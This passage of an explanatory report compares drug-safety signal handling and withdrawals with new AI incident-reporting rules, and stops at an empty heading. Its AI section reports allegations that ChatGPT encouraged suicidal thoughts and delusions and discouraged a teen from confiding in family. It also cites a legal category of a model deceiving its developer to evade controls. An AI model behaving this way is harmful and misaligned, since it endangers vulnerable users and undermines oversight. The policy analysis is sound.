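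EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows similar proportions. EudraVigilance is the EU's database of case reports. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025 and sent 33 of them to the PRAC, and national regulators sent another 27. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended label changes for 26 of these 60 signals, closed 12 with routine monitoring and sent one to a referral. It was still assessing the other 21. Two-thirds of the 39 signals it had finished with led to a recommendation to change the label.

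These label changes differ greatly in importance. One added eyelash growth as a side effect of the cancer drug afatinib, and another added circulatory shock for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The number of label changes is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the committee prevents.

### Which signals lead to a label change

Insani and colleagues, who found that signals with at least three kinds of evidence were much more likely to change a label, identified three other predictors:

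| Feature | Odds ratio for a label change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism | 3.9 (1.9 to 8.0) |
| A serious harm | 4.2 (1.3 to 13.9) |
| A drug no more than five years old | 3.9 (1.2 to 12.7) |

The lack of a plausible mechanism can count against a signal. The committee rejected a signal linking two arthritis drugs, adalimumab and infliximab, to brain tumours partly because the drugs' molecules are probably too large to enter the brain. But the figure for mechanism may be inflated. The researchers counted a mechanism as plausible if the assessors had discussed one, and assessors who already suspect a drug have more reason to look for an explanation.

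An unusually high share of reports in the database did not predict a label change. Cases in which the harm returned when the patient restarted the drug were not a statistically significant predictor either. Regulators may already have used both kinds of evidence to decide which signals the committee should consider, so these results don't show that either kind is useless.

### Hydroxyethyl starch: nine years from the first recommendation to suspension

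Hospitals used infusions of hydroxyethyl starch to restore blood volume in patients who had lost blood or were in shock. In 2012 a Scandinavian trial of 798 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that 51% of those given starch died within 90 days, compared with 43% of those given a salt solution, the usual alternative. More of the starch patients also needed dialysis or similar treatment for failing kidneys.

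Germany asked for an EU review that November. In June 2013 the PRAC recommended suspending the infusions because their benefits no longer outweighed their risks. The manufacturers asked for a re-examination, and Britain suspended the products and started an urgent procedure. In October, after considering more evidence, the committee instead recommended banning starch for patients who were critically ill or had sepsis or burns, but allowing it for sudden blood loss when salt solutions alone were not enough. The CMDh agreed by a majority, and the Commission made the restrictions binding in December.

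There was a reasonable case for this compromise, because the clearest evidence of harm came from patients in intensive care and some anaesthetists thought starch helped during heavy bleeding. The committee required studies of whether doctors were following the restrictions.

The existing restrictions on starch infusions were often not followed. Among the patients studied who received starch, about 9% were critically ill and 3% to 4% had sepsis. Sweden started another urgent procedure in October 2017, and in January 2018 the PRAC again recommended suspension. A majority of the CMDh agreed, but the Commission asked both bodies to reconsider whether some patients needed starch and whether stronger restrictions could work. In May the PRAC repeated its recommendation. In June the CMDh reversed its position, voting to keep the infusions on sale, but only in hospitals whose staff had received training,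 and with prominent warnings on the packaging. The Commission adopted that plan in July.

A further study showed that doctors were still giving starch to patients who should not have had it. The PRAC recommended suspension again in February 2022, the CMDh agreed, and the Commission ordered it in May. Countries that considered starch essential could delay the suspension by up to 18 months.

Regulators had noticed the signal, and they spent most of the delay testing whether restrictions could keep the infusions away from the patients they harmed. Each test required another study of hospital practice. Trying restrictions once was defensible, but trying them again is much harder to justify, because regulators already knew that doctors were ignoring the rules and had a cheap alternative for most patients. The pharmacovigilance committee, the body with the most expertise in drug safety, had also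 recommended suspension twice that year.

### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

In July 2024 researchers at one American eye clinic reported a link between semaglutide, the GLP-1 drug sold as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, and non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION). In NAION the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply, and the patient suddenly loses vision in one eye, painlessly and sometimes permanently. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the clinic's hazard ratios as 4.28 for patients with diabetes and 7.64 for those who were overweight or obese, both with very wide confidence intervals.

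Two Danish register studies followed in December 2024. One covered all 424,152 people in Denmark with type 2 diabetes and found that those taking semaglutide had about twice the risk of NAION. The Danish Medicines Agency asked the PRAC to examine the studies, and the committee reached its conclusion in June 2025. The agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025) gives 30 September as the date of the EU label change. The FDA ordered its own warning on 9 November 2026, 28 months after the first study.

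| | EU, June 2025 | United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Semaglutide | All GLP-1 drugs |
| Conclusion | A very rare side effect | A "potential" increase in risk |
| Main evidence | Large observational studies, supported by trials | 126 pooled trials, Sentinel and published observational studies |
| If a patient develops NAION | Stop the drug | Consider stopping, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the risk |

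EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) estimates that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in people with type 2 diabetes, adding about 10 cases per 100,000 people treated for a year. The FDA's evidence points to a smaller increase. In its pooled trials of 134,253 patients, there were 6.4 cases per 100,000 person-years on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 on placebo or other treatments. But these rates come from only 15 cases, 10 of them on GLP-1 drugs. A rough confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.6 to 4.9, so the trials alone could not show whether the drugs raise the risk.

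The FDA also used Sentinel to compare people with type 2 diabetes who had started different drugs. The hazard ratio for GLP-1 drugs was 1.43 (1.02 to 2.01) compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, but 1.19 (0.91 to 1.54) compared with SGLT2 inhibitors. The second interval excludes a doubling of the risk. Both regulators could still be right, because Sentinel combined all the GLP-1 drugs and semaglutide may be riskier than the others.

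Evidence on the other drugs in the group is more limited. The Australian regulator, the TGA, found 36 reports of this kind of nerve damage in its database: 23 for semaglutide, 10 for tirzepatide and 3 for liraglutide. These counts may simply reflect how many people take each drug. The mechanism is also unclear. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) suggests that a rapid fall in blood sugar may play a part, but many users already have other risk factors, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea.

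The FDA's word "potential" fits this mixed evidence better than the EU's firmer conclusion. The EU was still right to act first. Its warning left the drug available and told patients to contact a doctor quickly if their sight suddenly worsened, so it would have done little harm if the link had turned out to be false.

The PRAC handled semaglutide as a follow-up to one of the manufacturer's regular safety reports, not as a signal or a referral. The semaglutide decision, one of the committee's best known of 2025, is therefore missing from that year's list of 60 signals, which means the signal statistics understate the committee's work.

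### What the recent reforms change

The Commission's 2023 proposal to reform EU pharmaceutical law would keep the PRAC and the CHMP but abolish several of EMA's more specialised committees. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the reform in December 2025.

The way signals reach the committee changed in August 2025, when companies no longer had to send EMA and national regulators a separate notice of each signal they validated. Companies must still monitor the EU database, report urgent safety problems and keep their labels up to date. Between February 2018 and December 2025, EMA and the national regulators received 61 of these notices, considered 13 valid, and confirmed one.

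## How long withdrawals take and how often warnings prove mistaken

Vioxx and benfluorex became notorious partly because they stayed on sale so long after the first warnings, so they are a poor guide to how long a withdrawal usually takes. Three Oxford researchers, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, tried to measure the usual delay in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched the WHO's lists of banned medicines, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals for every prescription drug that at least one country had removed because of an adverse reaction. They left out drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each remaining drug, they looked for the earliest published report of the harm that led to its withdrawal.

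| Median interval (range for the middle half of drugs) | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2 to 20) | 4 years (1 to 10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1 to 15) | 3 years (0 to 8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6 to 34) | 10 years (3 to 19) |

In their earlier review of drugs withdrawn over deaths, Onakpoya and colleagues measured the delay from the first reported death instead. Of 81 such drugs launched after 1950, 31 left a market within a year of that report and 12 in the second year. The other 38 (47%) stayed on sale for more than two years. The average delay was 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses and 13 years for drugs that killed through overdose. The longest delay was for the sedative phenobarbital, which was first linked to a death in a 1929 report and first withdrawn in 1985, in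 Sweden.

### Has action become faster?

In both reviews, the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner someone reported the harm. The time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently, and the researchers concluded that drugs now leave the market earlier mainly because reports arrive earlier.

Part of this trend is an artefact. A drug launched in 2005 could enter a study ending in 2014 only if it was withdrawn within nine years, whereas a drug launched in 1965 had almost fifty. Slow withdrawals of recent drugs are missing because they had not happened by the time the study ended. This makes every interval look shorter for newer drugs, including the time to the first report.

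The evidence on whether withdrawals have become faster is also mixed. In the larger review, more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all the withdrawals it covered. The researchers interpret this as a general improvement since thalidomide, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no consistent improvement.

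The time to withdrawal also seems to depend on the type of harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson examined 25 slimming drugs in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). The median time from first report to withdrawal was six months when the problem was heart damage and seven years when it was abuse or dependence.

Newer measurements are smaller and mostly start from approval:

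- Lane, Lynn and Shakir (2018) studied 18 products that the EU withdrew or suspended for safety reasons between July 2012 and the end of 2016. The time these products had spent on the market before the action increased over the period. That could mean slower regulators, or regulators finally dealing with older drugs.
- *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* covers very serious reactions that an American network of doctors investigated between 1997 and 2019. The first published account appeared a median of 7.5 years after approval. In 10 of 13 cases, a new warning followed in the same year or the next, so most of the delay came before publication.
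- The study of the FDA's 2007 powers could not establish whether the agency now acts sooner.

### The evidence behind withdrawals

Onakpoya and colleagues also graded the best evidence available before each of the 462 withdrawals. For 330 drugs (71%), the best evidence was case reports, a grade that also included some small comparative studies. For another 49, it was animal experiments. Reliance on case reports has fallen from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last figure is based on only 26 drugs.

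Case reports remain important, though this method can leave them out because it records only the strongest evidence for each drug. McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014), in *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*, listed every kind of evidence that regulators cited for 19 withdrawals between 2002 and 2011. They cited case reports for 18 of the drugs and randomised trials for 12. Regulators now usually have other evidence besides case reports, but a trial takes years. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that waiting for further studies may be one reason why withdrawals have not become faster.

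### Metamizole and the differences between countries

Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. European countries withdrew an average of about six drugs each, and African countries about one. Onakpoya and colleagues think harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer in Africa, where many regulators have little capacity to monitor them. But they had no data on which drugs each country had approved, so African countries may have withdrawn fewer drugs partly because fewer were sold there.

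Even well-equipped regulators disagree about withdrawals. The diabetes drug troglitazone, which damaged people's livers, was withdrawn in Britain in 1997, but the FDA kept it on sale with more liver tests until 2000. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found that 15 drugs withdrawn by the FDA are still approved in at least one EU country.

Countries have disagreed for decades about whether to allow the painkiller metamizole, also called dipyrone. It can cause agranulocytosis, a sudden loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in the mid-1970s, and it left the American market in 1976, according to Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025). Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. It stayed on sale in Germany, where the authorities have regularly written to doctors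 about the danger, most recently in December 2024, according to the German review *Metamizole* (2026).

The countries disagreed partly because estimates of the risk differed widely. An international study in the 1980s put it at about one case per million users for each week of treatment. After the drug's return to Sweden, researchers there estimated about one case per 1,400 prescriptions, which is hundreds of times higher if each prescription lasted a week or two. Ibuprofen and similar alternatives also have risks, including stomach bleeding and kidney damage.

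Finland tightened its precautions for metamizole in 2021, but new cases of agranulocytosis appeared. The manufacturer of a Finnish product containing the drug decided that the risk outweighed the benefit and asked to withdraw it. As EMA's assessment report explains, the Finnish regulator then started an urgent EU-wide review in 2024. The PRAC, EMA's safety committee, concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks, and in November the European Commission kept metamizole on the market with revised warnings. The manufacturer and the regulators reached opposite conclusions, but neither was unreasonable, given how uncertain the rate of agranulocytosis is.

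### What the delays leave out

The Oxford researchers studied only withdrawn drugs, so their collection omits every drug that regulators investigated and rightly kept on sale. It also omits harmful drugs that no country ever withdrew, which would have the longest delays. The median of six years therefore applies only to withdrawn drugs and cannot predict what will happen after a new report.

The first report was usually not enough to act on. Someone who now knows that a drug damages the liver can search old journals and find the first case, but a regulator at the time saw that case among thousands of others. European regulators confirm only a small fraction of the potential signals they review. Withdrawing drugs at the first report would have taken a large share of them off the market for no good reason. It would be fairer to measure the delay from the date when the evidence first justified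 action, but people disagree about that date, as they still do over Vioxx.

The length of a delay also depends on which report and which withdrawal or suspension are counted. The Oxford list of slimming drugs dates the first report about benfluorex to 2003, which makes the delay six years, but a Marseille cardiologist had reported a case in 1999, which would make it ten. The list gives sibutramine a delay of zero because Italy briefly suspended it in 2002, within a year of the first reports, although most European and American patients could get it until 2010.

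Finally, the intervals don't reflect warnings and restrictions. If a regulator bans a drug for the patients most at risk after one year and for everyone after eight, the study records eight years, although most of the harm may have stopped after the first year.

### Bendectin: a harmless drug that left the market

Regulators and companies can also make the opposite mistake of withdrawing a useful drug. The best-documented case is Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy that combined the antihistamine doxylamine with vitamin B6. Tens of millions of women took it after its launch in 1956. In the late 1970s parents began to sue the manufacturer, Merrell, claiming that the drug had caused birth defects.

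Suspicion of Bendectin was understandable because doctors had also prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, and Bendectin's maker, Merrell, had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States. William McBride, who had helped to expose thalidomide's dangers, testified against Bendectin. An Australian tribunal later struck him off the medical register for falsifying data in an experiment on another drug.

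With such a popular drug, some women who took it were bound to have babies with birth defects, even if it was harmless. If 3% of all babies have a major defect and a million pregnant women take a harmless pill, 30,000 will have an affected child. Comparative studies are needed to distinguish these coincidences from harm, because case reports cannot. A 1994 meta-analysis of 27 studies found a relative risk of 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.04, so the data were consistent with an increase of no more than about 4%. Birth defects also did not become less common after women stopped taking the drug.

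Merrell stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits and insurance. The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal, and later formally stated that it was not for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose after the withdrawal. American women had no approved drug for nausea in pregnancy for thirty years, although Canadian women could still get the same combination. It returned to the American market in 2013 as a prescription drug called Diclegis.

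The loss to each woman was probably modest. In the trial that supported the 2013 approval, scores on a symptom scale from 3 to 15 fell by 4.8 points with the drug and 3.9 with placebo. But the loss affected a very large number of women, who gained nothing in return.

### Varenicline: a warning that a large trial did not support

Varenicline, sold as Chantix or Champix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in 2006, soon began to receive reports of depression, aggression and suicide among users, and added a boxed warning in July 2009. The reports were hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood and irritability, and smokers have higher rates of mental illness than other people.

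The FDA also used its new powers to require a trial, EAGLES, which assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion (an antidepressant), nicotine patches or placebo for twelve weeks. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. The researchers counted moderate and severe psychiatric events, such as depression, panic and suicidal thoughts, and published the results in 2016.

| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
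|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric events, people with no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric events, people with a psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Stopped smoking from week 9 to week 24 | 21.8% | 16.2% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

Among people with a psychiatric history, the difference between varenicline and placebo was 1.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.6, so the trial did not rule out a small increase in that group. It had also enrolled only people whose illness was stable. The trial could not settle whether varenicline raises the risk of suicide either. None of the roughly 2,000 people who took the drug killed themselves, but by the rule of three the true risk over the trial could have been as high as 1 in 670. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning but left a milder one on the label.

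The boxed warning lasted more than seven years. Based on the trial's results, about 60 fewer people would have stopped smoking by week 24 for every 1,000 who used a patch instead of varenicline, and about 120 fewer for every 1,000 who tried to stop without any drug. Nobody knows how many smokers the warning deterred from using varenicline, but smoking kills so many of those who continue that even a small number would matter.

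Warning doctors in 2009 was reasonable, given the alarming reports and the lack of a large trial. The time taken to check those reports is harder to defend, since smokers are easy to recruit and the trial treated each person for only twelve weeks.

### Alosetron and clozapine: real harms, excessive remedies

A warning can correctly identify a harm and still lead to the wrong action. The FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Some users developed ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and others had severe constipation that led to surgery or death. The manufacturer withdrew the drug that November. The risk of ischaemic colitis was about 2 in 1,000 over three months, which is high for a drug that treats a non-fatal disease.

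The disease made it impossible for some women to work or leave the house, and nothing else had helped them. Many wrote to the FDA asking for the drug back. In June 2002 the agency allowed its return at a lower starting dose, only for women with severe symptoms who had not improved on other treatments. Only doctors enrolled in a special programme could prescribe it. These patients had gone without the drug for about eighteen months. The FDA had never before let a drug back after a safety withdrawal, and the same restrictions could have been tried before the drug was withdrawn.

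In 1975 eight patients in Finland died after clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, destroyed their white blood cells. Finland withdrew it, and the manufacturer stopped selling or testing it in several other countries. American patients could not get it until after the FDA approved it in 1989, based on a trial in people whom other drugs had failed. In that trial, 30% improved on clozapine and 4% on an older drug. Over those fourteen years, many people with severe schizophrenia went without the only treatment likely to help them.

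Regular blood tests made clozapine's return possible. In the first five years of American monitoring, 382 of about 99,500 patients developed agranulocytosis, but only 12 died of it, because doctors usually caught the problem in time. However, the programme enforced testing by barring pharmacists from dispensing the drug until the required paperwork was complete, and a patient who misses clozapine for two days has to start again at a very low dose. A missing form could therefore interrupt the treatment of someone at high risk of psychosis or suicide. The FDA ended the programme in June 2025 but still recommends the tests. No one knows how many patients went without clozapine because of the paperwork, or whether deaths will rise now that testing depends on doctors alone.

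Regulators can sometimes avoid a drug's long absence from the market by suspending it while they investigate. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, left the American market in 2005 after it caused fatal brain infections, and returned in 2006 with safeguards. Onakpoya and colleagues want regulators to consider such suspensions whenever they receive reports of deaths. They also suggest using a 90% confidence interval for deaths instead of the usual 95%. For a harmless drug, this would double the chance of a false alarm in a single test from 2.5% to 5%. That increase may be acceptable in exchange for catching a fatal harm sooner, but only if regulators can lift a suspension as quickly as they impose it.

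### How common is each error?

Withdrawals are rare. Onakpoya and colleagues cite withdrawal rates of under 2% for new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. Warnings are much more common. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* describes a study in which 71 of 222 drugs approved in the 2000s later had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety announcement. Warnings seldom lead to withdrawal. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* puts the share of drugs withdrawn after a warning at 5% to 7%.

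*Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, by Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, is the best attempt to judge whether withdrawals were justified. For 83 drugs, they asked whether doctors could have identified the patients at risk, monitored them or prevented the harm, and whether the benefits still outweighed the harm. They judged 80 of the withdrawals (96%) justified. The exceptions were clozapine, injected domperidone (a drug against nausea) and the antidepressant nomifensine.

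That 96% is far too favorable, because the method assumes that the drug caused the deaths and evaluates only whether withdrawal was a suitable response. The "justified" list includes rosiglitazone, on which the FDA later reversed its position, and the painkiller celecoxib, which doctors still prescribe widely.

Researchers had carried out further studies on 57 of the 83 drugs in the same paper, usually after the withdrawal, and confirmed the link with the harm for 52. They failed to confirm it for five, and nobody had studied the other 26. About 6% of the withdrawals lacked a confirmed cause if all 26 unstudied suspicions were correct, and 37% if all were wrong. The true figure is probably nearer 6%, since many of the unstudied reactions were hard to mistake, but this is a guess. These figures cover only withdrawals over deaths, where regulators had the strongest reasons to act.

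Counting the drugs that return gives a much lower number. Bindel and Seifert found that 166 drugs had left the American market since 1955 and four had come back: alosetron, doxylamine, the bowel drug tegaserod, and fenfluramine, which now treats a rare form of epilepsy. Only doxylamine returned because the suspected harm had been disproved. But a company has little reason to pay for new studies of a drug with an expired patent and a bad reputation, so most mistaken withdrawals would never be corrected.

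Even less is known about mistaken warnings. Researchers often found no published study to support the FDA's action on a signal, but that does not make the warning false. Regulators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also give different warnings about the same drugs, according to an editorial by Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller that Schneider quotes. Some of these countries must be warning too much or too little, but the comparison cannot show which.

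No one has measured how often harmful drugs stay on sale too long. The finding that 47% of fatal drugs took more than two years to withdraw covers only drugs that regulators eventually withdrew, and some of those delays were reasonable. To measure both this error and mistaken warnings, researchers would have to take every signal raised in a given year, including those that regulators dismissed, and find out a decade later which drugs had caused the harm. Published lists of signals make the first step possible, but the second would mean paying to study drugs that are no longer sold and suspicions that have since been dropped.

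## How harms from released AI models are reported

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious harms, but the rules are new and cover few events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. New York followed in December 2025.

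### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate duties, one for general-purpose models and one for AI systems in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of such models |
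| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | A national authority or the AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its financial regulator |
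| Possible action | Evaluate, restrict or recall the model; fines | Restrict, withdraw or recall the system; fines | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised several of these terms as vague.

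Article 55 of the EU AI Act only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must explain the cause, including what users typed and what the model produced. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media.

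Under the code, a company must report a harm if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to it. This is a higher threshold than in drug safety, where a manufacturer must pass on a relative's suspicion even if it disagrees. An AI company that considers the link unlikely does not have to report the case.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* uses a similar test. After receiving a report, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the European Commission about the incident whether or not it acts. This duty applies to almost no systems yet, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 EU law that postponed those rules, also sends some reports to the AI Office,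 mainly when the same company made both the system and the underlying model. In those cases the Office can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties for failing to cooperate.

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
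- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, because it can happen without the model escaping anyone's control. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, that might not qualify either. In the EU, both could count as serious incidents.

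The public sees little of what companies report. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office also accepts reports from the public, but SB 53 does not let it order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

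### Public incident databases

Private organisations have collected reports of AI incidents for years. Anyone can submit a report to the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones to publish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news reports of incidents.

These databases show what kinds of harm have occurred, but they are poorly suited to finding signals about a particular model. Dai, Raji and colleagues (*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2025) point out that the entries are mostly news events involving any AI system. One entry described the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, which shows that the police misused the software but says little about how often it fails. Wei and Heim add that the entries often lack the technical detail needed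 to prevent similar incidents, and that most of the main contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that have those details.

A count of entries is even harder to interpret than a count of drug reports. Neither count has a denominator, but the number of entries also depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. A hundred similar complaints that never reach the press may not appear.

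### Proposed reporting systems

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) studied reporting systems in medicine, transport and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events at first, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, while letting users and businesses report anything else voluntarily. They argue that a broad duty would overwhelm the agency receiving reports with trivial ones. They also recommend sending reports to existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for a faulty AI medical device, and regularly revising the list of reportable events.

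The weakness of this design is that a narrow list cannot include harms nobody foresaw. Discovering those harms would depend on voluntary reports, and in the typical study of drug reporting, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

Wei and Heim compared nine industries and concluded that one reporting system can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear punishment don't report their mistakes. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator usually cannot use the reports against them. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a system, since they compete fiercely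 and share little technical information.

Mandatory reporting also has problems. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13%.

Dai and colleagues propose something closer to the Yellow Card scheme. People would report bad experiences with a specific AI system, and the scheme's operator would look for patterns in the reports, having decided in advance which ones would trigger action. In one of their examples, a hospital collects complaints about software that writes up doctors' appointments. The hospital notices that the errors cluster in visits about pregnancy complications, warns its staff and tells the manufacturer.

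Such a scheme could find problems no one had thought to test for. It would also share the faults of spontaneous drug reporting, including surges in reports after publicity. An AI company running its own scheme would know how many people use the product, but it would have less reason than an outsider to publish an embarrassing pattern.

### Chatbots, suicide and delusions

The best-known suspected harm from chatbots became public through lawsuits and the press, not through these reporting systems. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. Seven more suits followed in November, four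 over suicides and the others over delusions and similar harm. Most of the complaints centred on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

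Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

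The states may not need to prove that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, because a company can mislead customers about a risk whose size nobody knows.

### Why the number of cases does not settle the cause

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares equal roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that the estimates could change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

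These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because the users at risk may differ from other people before they use it, as smokers may before they take varenicline. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot for help, and someone entering a manic phase may talk to it all night.

Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If a tenth of them had discussed their plans with it, there would be about 7,200 disturbing transcripts a year, though the chatbot had caused none of the deaths.

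If the chatbot raised the suicide rate among its users by 5%, it would cause 3,600 more deaths a year. Differences between users and non-users could easily hide that increase, because the total would rise only from 72,000 to 75,600. If the chatbot instead lowered the rate by 5%, by persuading some people to get help, it would save 3,600 lives a year, but some families would still lose children and could find terrible conversations on their phones. A dozen or even a few hundred known cases are therefore compatible with the chatbot raising the suicide rate, lowering it or having no effect.

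Chatbot transcripts are much better evidence about an individual case than most drug reports are. They record exactly what the chatbot wrote and when, and a court may find that particular replies contributed to a death. But they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or how many others it helped.

Trials have been too small to show whether chatbots affect the risk of suicide. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. At the world's average suicide rate, the expected number of suicides in a group that size over four weeks is less than 0.01. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubled suicide rate would need about 260,000 people in each group for a year. OpenAI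 has enough users for such a comparison, but it generally does not learn which of them die.

OpenAI has measured the quality of its models' responses, which is easier to measure than deaths. Clinicians who reviewed responses to difficult mental-health conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. That is a good reason to prefer the newer model, but it does not show that fewer people will die, just as lower blood sugar did not show that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone protected the heart.

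### The changes to GPT-4o and its retirement

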